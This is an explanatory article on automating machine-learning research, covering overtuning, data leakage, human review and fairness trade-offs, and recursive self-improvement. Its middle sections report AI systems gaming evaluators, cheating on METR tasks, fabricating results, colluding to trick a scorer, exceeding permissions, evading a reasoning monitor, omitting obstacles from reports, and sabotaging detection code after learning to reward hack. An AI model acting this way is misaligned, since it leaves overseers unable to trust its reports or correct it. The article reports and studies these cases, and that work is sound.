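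From the logs, the main problem appears to have been poor judgement about when to continue and when to change course. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, when a quick test gave some positive results. Its later comparison with a rival method that had the same training budget overturned the paper's main claim. The tabular agent also abandoned its most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. Both agents spent less than half of the $3,000, even though neither considered its paper good enough.

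Over about 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, and it flagged many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and did not rethink the experiments. This doesn't show that AI can judge research better than it can produce it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

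The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers, and each agent produced minor findings that interested the graders. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. When the tabular agent got a result that seemed to reverse its negative finding, it checked the statistics and found an error.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. The graders had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less open to another approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex produced similar failures, so the choice of model and surrounding software probably doesn't explain the result. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. Their finding fits what OpenAI's researchers said about newer models in November,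 that agents still fell short in research taste.

How much this weakness affects the pace of AI development depends on how much progress comes from open-ended research and how much comes from raising well-defined scores. Kirgis and colleagues do not know the split. If most progress comes from making training code faster and tuning known methods, agents could do a large share of the work even if they never write a paper that NeurIPS would accept.

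## How do automated searches go wrong?

A search keeps whichever candidate scores highest. A candidate can score high because it is a good model, but also because of luck, leaked answers or loopholes in the evaluator. A search that tries thousands of candidates is likely to find some that benefit from each of these.

### The luckiest of a thousand

Suppose a search tests 1,000 candidates that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and scores each one on 1,000 validation examples. Chance alone will spread the scores around 90% with a standard error of

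$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095,$$

or 0.95 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 3.2 standard errors above the middle. The best candidate will therefore appear to reach 90 + 3.2 × 0.95, or about 93%, although it is no better than the others.

The same calculation for other sizes gives these apparent accuracies for the winner:

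| Candidates tried | 1,000 validation examples | 20,000 validation examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 93.1% | 90.7% |
| 10,000 | 93.7% | 90.8% |

Adding validation examples helps much more than cutting the number of candidates. This kind of luck matters little for the bank, which has 20,000 validation loans. In practice the error is usually smaller than in the table, because candidates scored on the same examples tend to make many of the same mistakes.

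Candidate models usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If their true accuracies average 90% with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 1,000 candidates will score about 93.5% on 1,000 examples, but its true accuracy will average about 90.8%. Only about 0.8 points of the apparent 3.5-point improvement are real.

Checking the winning model on the untouched test set gives a fairer estimate of its performance, but the search may still have picked the wrong model. More reliable validation scores would improve the choice. Retraining the leading candidates with new random seeds reduces the effect of luck in training, but a model that happens to suit the validation examples will still score too well on them. The training and validation data should therefore be split again too.

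Schneider, Bischl and Feurer measured how often a search ends up with a worse model than one it had already found. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning and express it as a share of what the search could have gained:

$$\text{relative overtuning} = \frac{\text{test error of the final choice} - \text{lowest test error of any leader so far}}{\text{test error of the first setting} - \text{lowest test error of any leader so far}}$$

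If the bank's first setting has a 10% test error, a later leader has 8% and the final choice has 8.5%, the result is 0.25, meaning the search has lost a quarter of the possible gain. A value above 1 means the bank would have done better to keep its first setting.

In a reanalysis of records from seven large tuning studies, about 60% of the runs had no overtuning, and about 10% had an overtuning value above 1. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning could barely improve the test result, because the formula then divides by almost zero. One study showed almost no overtuning, while two had severe cases in more than 15% of runs.

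In a closer analysis of small tables of 500 to 5,000 rows, five rounds of five-fold cross-validation cut the odds of overtuning by about 38% compared with a single validation set, and having 5,000 rows instead of 500 cut them by about 47%. Bayesian optimisation overtuned slightly more often than random search, but less severely. Stopping the search early helped only a little. In an earlier study that Schneider and colleagues cite, reserving extra data just for the final selection made the resulting models worse because it left less data for the search. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) calls overtuning an open problem.

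A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. Each time a team changes a model in response to a test result, the test set becomes a little more like a validation set. Competition organisers therefore limit how often entrants can submit and keep some of the data for a final ranking. In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a stricter rule, under which a leaderboard shows a new score only if it clearly beats the entrant's previous best. In ordinary use the damage may be modest. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Kaggle competitions that found little sign of substantial overfitting, even though entrants had repeatedly scored their models against the public test data.

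### Leaked answers

An untouched test set won't reveal a mistake that affects every part of the data. Suppose the bank's table has a column for calls from the debt-collection team. Borrowers receive those calls after they stop paying, so the column nearly reveals which borrowers stopped. The model that the search selects will rely heavily on this column. It will do very well on the validation and test sets, then fail on new applicants, who have had no calls yet. This is data leakage, in which a model learns from information that it won't have when it is used. A milder form occurs when a program fills in missing values with averages from the whole table before splitting it, which lets the test rows influence the training rows.

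AutoML systems built on language models write their own data preparation, so they can introduce errors such as data leaks. In *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*, Du, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 of these systems. Every paper judged its system by final performance, and none measured whether the individual decisions were sound. A leak raises final performance, so a system that introduces one scores higher under this kind of evaluation.

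Du and colleagues built an auditor that reads an agent's log after a run. A language model rates each decision for appropriateness, consistency, completeness, efficiency and risk, and the auditor flags those that score badly. They tested it on 125 decisions across five datasets. In 75 of those decisions they had planted faults, such as scaling the data before splitting it or shuffling records that should stay in date order. The auditor caught 68 of the 75 faulty decisions and wrongly flagged five of the 50 sound ones.

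Real logs would probably contain a much smaller share of faults. If 50 decisions in 1,000 were faulty, the same rates would give about 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. The planted faults may also have been easier to spot than natural ones, since the auditor mostly missed faults where the log didn't describe an obvious error. In a separate test on 60 short passages of reasoning, the auditor detected only six of the 12 in which the agent's explanation did not match its actions.

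Other systems check the work before the agent goes on. *Validation-Gated ML Pipeline Synthesis with Expert-Grounded Self-Evolving Skills* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoML, which stops after each of four phases. Ordinary code checks that the expected files exist and that the programs finished, and a language model checks whether the output makes sense for the task. In one example, the agent had rescaled CT scans with a method meant for MRI scans. The program ran without an error and produced files in the right format, and only the language model's check caught the mistake. That check depends on reference notes about how each kind of data should look, so it will probably miss errors that the notes don't cover.

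Language models add a form of leakage that is harder to rule out, called benchmark contamination, in which the text a model trained on includes test questions or close copies of them. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested for this by writing more than a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular public set. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that could more easily reproduce the public questions tended to drop further. The leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. Contamination can therefore inflate a score without accounting for most of it, and checking for it requires fresh questions or, as Kirgis and colleagues used, unpublished research.

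### Raising the score without doing the task

In specification gaming, a candidate earns a high score in a way that the test's designers did not intend. Reinforcement learning specialists call it reward hacking. It does not require any intent to deceive, since random mutation and selection can produce it.

In 2018 Joel Lehman and colleagues published a collection of such cases from researchers who work with simulated evolution. In one, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could travel across the ground, and scored them on speed. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, which moved them quickly for a moment. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed. In another case, researchers used GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, to fix a program that sorted lists. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so the evolved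 program returned an empty list every time. In a third case, GenProg's tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. The evolved program deleted the file, and the comparison then showed no difference.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves during the test. Ofria then made the inputs random.

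Language models can find these loopholes in far more complicated evaluators. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced a system that writes and evolves kernels in CUDA, the programming language for NVIDIA's chips. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Outside programmers soon reran some of them and found that one kernel with a reported speedup of about 150 times was about three times slower than the standard version.

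The evaluator was supposed to reject any kernel that gave wrong answers. A flaw in how it handled memory let some kernels avoid that check, apparently because the correct answers were still in memory from an earlier step. A kernel that skips most of the calculation will finish early. Sakana acknowledged within days that its system had found a way to cheat, and said it was strengthening the evaluator and revising its claims. Later that year, it published a stricter benchmark for kernels.

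Physical limits can expose some false speedups. A kernel that has to read two gigabytes from memory on a chip that can read two terabytes a second needs at least a thousandth of a second, so any shorter measured time must be a mistake. Evaluators can also use fresh random inputs, clear the memory between runs and keep the correct answers in a separate process. These fixes work only for loopholes somebody has thought of. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, got a perfect score by removing the markers its checking program relied on.

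### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating also makes it harder to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task ruled out. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

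| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The standard rule counts attempts where the model cheated as failures, which can make the model look too weak because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting those attempts as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so the interval became too wide to be useful.

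METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It also noted that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Five months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still described such abilities as getting harder to measure.

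OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its own report on the model, according to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. METR credited OpenAI with monitoring its internal use of the model, sharing the incidents it found and not training the model's written reasoning to look better. Such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

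In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had worked together to trick the test's scorer (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and published the result in a product announcement. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, as Ofria's organisms did.

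METR had warned that a fall in visible misbehaviour could mean that models had learned to avoid detection. Evidence from the next release gives that worry some support. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. These omissions may do the most harm to anyone who uses agents to run experiments, because researchers can't correct for a problem they don't hear about.

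### How faults pass into later models

Developers often train new models on text that older models wrote, after removing bad examples. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can still pass from the older model to the new one, even when the text has no visible connection to that trait. They called this subliminal learning.

Researchers told one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter removed anything that was not a plain list. They then trained a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of these lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before the training and about 60% afterwards. Lists from a teacher without the owl instruction had no such effect.

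The trait can also be harmful. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher, a version of GPT-4.1 that gave malicious answers to ordinary questions after being trained on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's lists and trained students on the rest. Those students gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of a normal teacher.

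The effect depends on the two models starting from the same weights, and a short calculation shows why. Let $\delta$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the number lists respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. One training step of size $\alpha$ towards those outputs changes the student's weights by $\alpha J^{\top}J\delta$, and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

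$$\delta \cdot \alpha J^{\top} J \delta = \alpha\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The student therefore either moves towards the teacher's weights or stays where it is, whatever the lists are about. The result covers only a small step from a shared starting point. If the student starts from different weights, copying the teacher's outputs need not bring its weights closer to the teacher's. In the experiments, the trait generally did not pass between different base models.

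Given this limit, one remedy may be to generate training data with a model from another family. Cloud and colleagues also recommend recording which model produced which data and testing for more than visible behaviour. Their student models trained almost entirely on one teacher's output, so the experiments don't show how strong the effect is when such text is a small part of a large, varied dataset.

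Anthropic studied another failure, in which a model learns to cheat during training and then becomes worse in other ways. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, using either specially written documents or the model's instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed cheating. One trick was to end the program early with an exit code that signals success, so the tests never ran.

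The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave on tests unrelated to cheating at code. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its answers involved private reasoning about how to appear harmless while hiding those goals. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

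MacDiarmid and colleagues found three measures that helped: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. With the third, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. They think a model that cheats against its instructions learns to see itself as one that does wrong, and that giving it permission prevents this, so it learns only to cheat on those tasks. Anthropic said it had started using this technique, called inoculation prompting, in training Claude.

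The researchers made cheating more likely than usual by choosing exploitable tasks and describing the tricks to the model in advance. They also considered the resulting model easy to catch, because much of its misbehaviour was obvious. The experiment is good evidence that a loophole in a training task can cause harm well beyond that task, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

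## Which decisions still need people, and why?

People still need to make some decisions in machine learning because software makes them badly. For example, an AutoML system predicting loan defaults may not notice that a column of debt-collection calls reveals which borrowers defaulted, so someone who knows how the bank works has to check the data. Better systems should need less of this help, and agents already do some jobs fairly reliably, such as monitoring training runs.

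Other decisions need somebody who is entitled to make them and will answer for the result. One example is whether the bank should accept more defaults to turn away fewer good borrowers. Even if a system could predict the consequences perfectly, the choice would still belong to the bank, which lends the money and must justify its decisions to applicants and the regulator. The bank can delegate the choice to software, as its board delegates to staff, but however capable the software is, somebody must still decide to delegate and remain accountable for the result.

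Most stages of a project involve some of both:

| Stage | What a search or agent can do | What a person supplies | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Suggest something to predict | The purpose, and whether to build a model at all | The model predicts missed payments when the losses come from borrowers who stop paying |
| Choosing data | Fill gaps, flag odd columns and small groups | Knowledge of how the records arose, and permission to use them | The model learns from leaked answers or repeats past discrimination |
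| Setting the search space | Propose methods and ranges | Limits on cost and complexity | The winner is too complicated for staff to explain to a refused applicant |
| Choosing the score | Calculate any score and compare trade-offs | A view on which errors matter most, and to whom | The most accurate model wins, whoever bears its mistakes |
| Interpreting results | Repeat runs, compare groups, draft a report | Knowledge of the business, and readiness to reject a good score | A lucky or leaky model passes |
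| Approving deployment | Check the model against agreed limits | Authority to accept the remaining risk | Nobody can answer for the harm |
| Monitoring | Track errors and raise alarms | A decision to stop or change the system, and attention to complaints | The model goes on refusing good borrowers, who never get a loan and so never show that they would have repaid |

How people frame the problem can matter more than anything the search does later. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Fairness be Automated?*, give the example of a town that could use machine learning to detect welfare fraud, or to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. An AutoML system could build either model, but choosing between them is a judgement about what the town owes its residents.

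*Whither AutoML?* (2021) reports interviews with 16 people who had used AutoML at work. They spent about half their time preparing data and did roughly 80% of those tasks by hand. The four who described turning business requirements into objectives for a model all did it manually. The interviews took place in 2019 and early 2020, so agents can probably do more of the data preparation now, but there is less reason to expect a change in who sets the objectives.

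### Choosing between two loan models

Suppose the search produces two models, and the bank compares them on its 20,000 validation loans. People in a larger ethnic group took out 16,000 of these loans and repaid 90% of them. People in a smaller group took out the other 4,000 and repaid 80%.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.6% | 88.6% |
| Good borrowers refused, larger group | 720 (5%) | 1,152 (8%) |
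| Good borrowers refused, smaller group | 480 (15%) | 288 (9%) |
| Defaulters approved, larger group | 640 (40%) | 560 (35%) |
| Defaulters approved, smaller group | 240 (30%) | 280 (35%) |

X makes 200 fewer mistakes than Y, but it refuses good borrowers in the smaller group at three times the rate in the larger one. Y nearly closes that gap by refusing 192 fewer good borrowers in the smaller group and 432 more in the larger one. The accuracy figures also don't show which would earn the bank more money. Y refuses 240 more good borrowers in total but approves 40 fewer defaulters, so it earns more if an average default costs the bank over six times what a repaid loan brings in.

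Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness, and they can disagree. Y comes close to equalised odds, which requires the same error rates in both groups. It fails demographic parity, which requires the same approval rate, because it approves 86.3% of the larger group and 79.8% of the smaller. No useful model could meet both requirements here. If a model approves a share $t$ of good borrowers and a share $f$ of defaulters in each group, and a share $p$ of the group repays, its approval rate for that group is

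$$t\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p$$

Since $p$ differs between the groups, their approval rates can match only if $t = f$, meaning the model approves defaulters at the same rate as everyone else.

Weerts and colleagues explain that the case for demographic parity depends partly on why the groups differ and on how much a mistake harms the people affected. The smaller group's higher default rate might reflect past injustice or a flaw in how the bank recorded defaults, and people cannot tell which from the table of loans alone.

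A search can still make the choice clearer. Given two scores, such as accuracy and the gap between groups, it can discard every model that another model matches or beats on both. The remaining models form a trade-off curve, or Pareto front. X and Y could both lie on it, and more computing would not show which is right, because that depends on how much accuracy is worth giving up for a smaller gap.

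### Should the search have a fairness limit?

The bank could decide in advance that the refusal rates for good borrowers may differ by at most, say, five percentage points. The search would then return Y, the most accurate model within that limit.

There is a good case for considering fairness during the search instead of checking it at the end, when the search may already have discarded every acceptable model. Weerts and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Perrone and colleagues in which tuning ordinary methods under a fairness limit worked as well as, or better than, tuning methods designed for fairness. In another study they cite, a targeted search improved fairness measures while slightly reducing accuracy. The approach also works with many kinds of model and most fairness measures, and the tool can include a sound evaluation procedure so that users don't have to design one themselves and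 risk getting it wrong.

A limit can also hide good options. If a model with a gap of 5.1 points were much more accurate, the bank would never find out. Weerts and colleagues favour showing the whole curve, partly because people revise their view of what is fair as they learn what is possible. They suggest research on combining a limit with the curve, so that a search uses no computing on clearly unacceptable models and maps the trade-offs among the rest.

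Fairness limits are less reliable for small groups. If a group has only 100 good borrowers and the true refusal rate is 9%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so a search that tries hundreds of models will find some that meet the limit by luck. A model can also satisfy a fairness measure without helping anyone, which is a form of specification gaming. For example, an employer could invite equal shares of men and women to interview by picking the least qualified women, few of whom would pass the interview. Weerts and colleagues think a search is unlikely to select anything so extreme, but they warn that milder versions are hard to detect.

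Sometimes the better remedy for unfairness lies outside the model. For example, a bank could offer a smaller loan instead of refusing one, so that misjudging an applicant would do less harm. A search over models would never find this option. Weerts and colleagues conclude that "fairness cannot be automated", although they support tools that help people work on it.

### Do users understand what the tools give them?

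Having a person in charge helps only if they can tell a good result from a bad one. *AutoDS* (2021) describes an experiment in which 30 professional data scientists had half an hour to build a model that predicts heart disease from the records of 303 patients. Half used an automated tool and half wrote code. All 15 who used the tool finished without a human error, compared with eight of the 15 who wrote code. The other seven made mistakes such as forgetting to hold back test data or reporting the wrong measure.

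Seven of the 15 participants edited the code of the tool's models. Two of them raised the score, two lowered it and three abandoned their edits. Seven of the 15 submitted a model that was not the tool's highest scorer, in some cases apparently because they had already put work into another one. People added little to routine model building on a small, clean table.

People's trust in a model does not closely follow its quality. *AutoML in The Wild* (2023) describes data scientists who trusted the models from an experimental tool less, even though it produced good ones quickly, largely because they could not see how the tool worked. *Fits and Starts* (2021) recounts a study in which people who interacted with a model became less confident in it, even when their guidance had made it more accurate. In *Trust in AutoML* (2020), giving users more information about a tool significantly raised both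 their trust and their understanding. Better understanding is welcome, but more trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it. A better test would be to plant a fault and count how many users find it.

Language models have made the tools easier to use. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management*, Yao, Zhang and Huang (2025) had 15 people build image and text classifiers, once by describing the task in plain language and once by writing code with AutoGluon. With the conversational tool, 14 people finished the image task and all 15 finished the text task, compared with 11 and 10 using code. They also took about half as long with the conversational tool. The sample was small, and nearly three-quarters of the participants already knew Python, so the study shows little about complete beginners. Some of the figures also conflict, as Yao, Zhang and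 Huang write that the tool eliminated syntax errors but list 2.1 per session in a table.

Yao and colleagues did not test whether users could spot a bad model, but one of their examples suggests why that matters. A user asked the tool to rotate the training images, make precise colour changes and add noise. The tool applied the rotation but replaced the rest with a simpler standard recipe. Somebody who could not read the code might easily have missed this.

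### When code arrives faster than people can review it

In companies that write software with AI, time is often the main difficulty. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output meant the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed per month. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

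The company reached its target after ten months. By then, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI system reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share of pull requests with a written human review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%, so nearly all of the decline in human review was in reviews with written comments.

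He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These crude measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Much of the lost review may have been unnecessary, or the harm from losing it may not have appeared yet.

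Evidence is mixed on how much review AI-written code needs. At one company, such code took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion but did not go through more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds.

Open-source AI projects show a similar decline in attention. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, counted human review comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 level for changes with traces of AI use and 46% for changes without them, so reviewers seem to have been stretched generally. Missed mistakes matter more when the code trains an AI model, because they may be hard to detect in the finished model and may require a new training run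 to fix.

### Automation bias

Overloaded reviewers are also more prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated suggestion too much, even when other information contradicts it. A loan officer who sees "refuse" on the screen may overlook payslips showing that the applicant could easily repay. Weerts and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which even machine-learning practitioners sometimes took the output of model-explanation tools at face value when it should have prompted further questions. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (2026) describes the related mistake of assuming that an agent will ask for help when it needs it.

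The approvals without comment at He and colleagues' company could reflect automation bias, but they do not prove it. A reviewer who reads a change carefully and has nothing to add leaves the same record as one who quickly clicks approve.

In 1996 experiments that Bodkin and colleagues cite, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Naming a responsible person may therefore improve checking as well as settle who answers for the result. This works only if that person has the time, information and power to refuse. Otherwise, they become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they could not understand or control.

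Staff may also lose their understanding of the engineering as agents take it over. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. As a company relies less on its staff to do the work, they could therefore become less fit to approve it.

### Every step, set gates or samples?

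Organisations can spread limited human attention in different ways:

| Form of review | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | Grows with every step the system takes | Tired reviewers approve without reading, and steps that look fine singly may add up to a mistake |
| Review at set gates | A few thorough reviews, during which work waits | Faults between gates that the summary leaves out |
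| Audit a sample | A fixed number of audits by skilled people | Rare faults, and harm that occurs before the audit |

Having a person approve every step works well for short tasks with dangerous actions, such as deleting data, but poorly for a search. If the bank's search tries 1,000 candidates and a person spends three minutes on each, the review takes 50 hours, mostly on models that the search will discard.

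Gates focus human review on decisions that are hard to reverse. The bank could approve the data and the score before the search starts, then examine the winning model before that model decides any loans. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that nearly every AI research system it covers keeps a checkpoint of this kind, for example before a laboratory experiment. Reviewers need to see more than the final output. In one test the survey describes, people gave a coding agent feedback based only on what its programs visibly did. The agent never fully completed a task, because many different faults in the code can produce the same visible result.

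People also need to set a gate's criteria before they see the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) warns that an agent trying to be helpful can otherwise end up p-hacking, or trying one analysis after another until something looks significant.

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" at AI companies. Independent auditors would pick a sample of research, such as a change to a training recipe, and have the people responsible explain it in a meeting without AI help. Staff would have to explain the design and the code, but not the inner workings of the model, which nobody fully understands. If they failed, any release that depended on the work would have to wait until they could explain it. No company has tried this yet. The auditors would need expert knowledge and months of inside access, and a company that chooses its own auditors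 could pressure them.

The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If a share $q$ of the work would fail and failures are independent, then $n$ random audits find at least one with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. When 25% of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. When 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits, and when 0.1% would fail, even a 90% chance takes about 2,300. Random audits can therefore reveal that a whole department has stopped understanding its work, but they will probably miss a single disastrous mistake. If a model's failure could do serious harm, somebody has to examine that model before its release.

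## Could AI-made improvements speed up further improvement?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. People disagree about how strong the effect has to be to count as RSI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham list commentators who apply the term to any feedback from one model to the next, and others who require faster-than-exponential growth or development without people. Anthropic describes "full" RSI as systems that can build their own successors entirely, while Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) allows "minimal human guidance". A company's announcement of RSI can therefore be true under one definition and false under another.

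It is clearer to separate three claims:

1. AI systems do part of the work of building AI.
2. This help makes AI progress faster than it would otherwise be.
3. The speed-up sustains itself, so that progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing.

The first claim is true, but similar claims are true of most technologies. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, for example. Judging the second requires a comparison with the pace of progress without AI. If an agent writes an experiment's code in an hour but the experiment then waits a week for chips, the project finishes only slightly sooner. The third is true only if each improvement leads to further improvements large enough to keep the process going. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel made Gemini's training slightly quicker, but a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity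 can at most double in speed.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that this need not happen if new ideas become harder to find.

### What Google's leaders said

In October 2026, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting to get onto the treadmill of recursive self-improvement (RSI). He made the remark in a video discussion Google published about Gemini 4 Argon, and Business Insider reported it on 15 October, according to IT之家's *谷歌布林重磅发声*.

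Google DeepMind's own safety report on Argon was more cautious, as relayed by the Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but the company found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its research, based on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. DeepMind also tracks Gemini's abilities with an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards, but this 30% faster pace was not a statistically significant change. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

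A few months of data could easily fail to show a real acceleration of 30%, so these results leave the second claim open at Google. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times in late November that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models' abilities. He did not say how large the effect was (unwire.hk, *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督*, 2026), so the Argon report remains the better evidence.

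The second claim has more support at Anthropic, where METR attributed most of a doubling in the pace of improvement to AI. A single doubling provides little evidence about the third claim, because a one-off gain could also produce it.

### When a fifth of the work stays slow

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes eight days. The other 20 days, perhaps spent waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next, do not change. The project takes 28 days, so it is 100/28, or about 3.6 times, faster. In general, if a share $s$ of the work becomes $k$ times faster, the overall speed-up is

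$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

| Share of work sped up | That work 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once AI has sped up 80% of the work tenfold, the unchanged part takes up 71% of the remaining time. Better coding agents then add little, and further gains must come from automating more kinds of work. By the same calculation, if the work that AI sped up had originally taken about 55% of the time, a 12-fold gain in staff productivity at Anthropic would only double its overall pace.

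This calculation holds the mix of work fixed, but in practice teams will do more of whatever has become easier, such as running small experiments, and some of that extra work will be useful. It also treats the unchanged share as permanent, although each new model may reduce it.

### Does each doubling lead to another?

Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation, ask what would happen if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. They focus on software efficiency, meaning how much a developer can get from the same computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles too. The question is how much further efficiency that extra effort produces. The usual model, which the economist Charles Jones developed for innovation in general, is

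$$\dot{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

Here $A$ is efficiency, $\dot{A}$ is its rate of improvement and $R$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. In the long run, each doubling of research effort yields $r$ doublings of efficiency.

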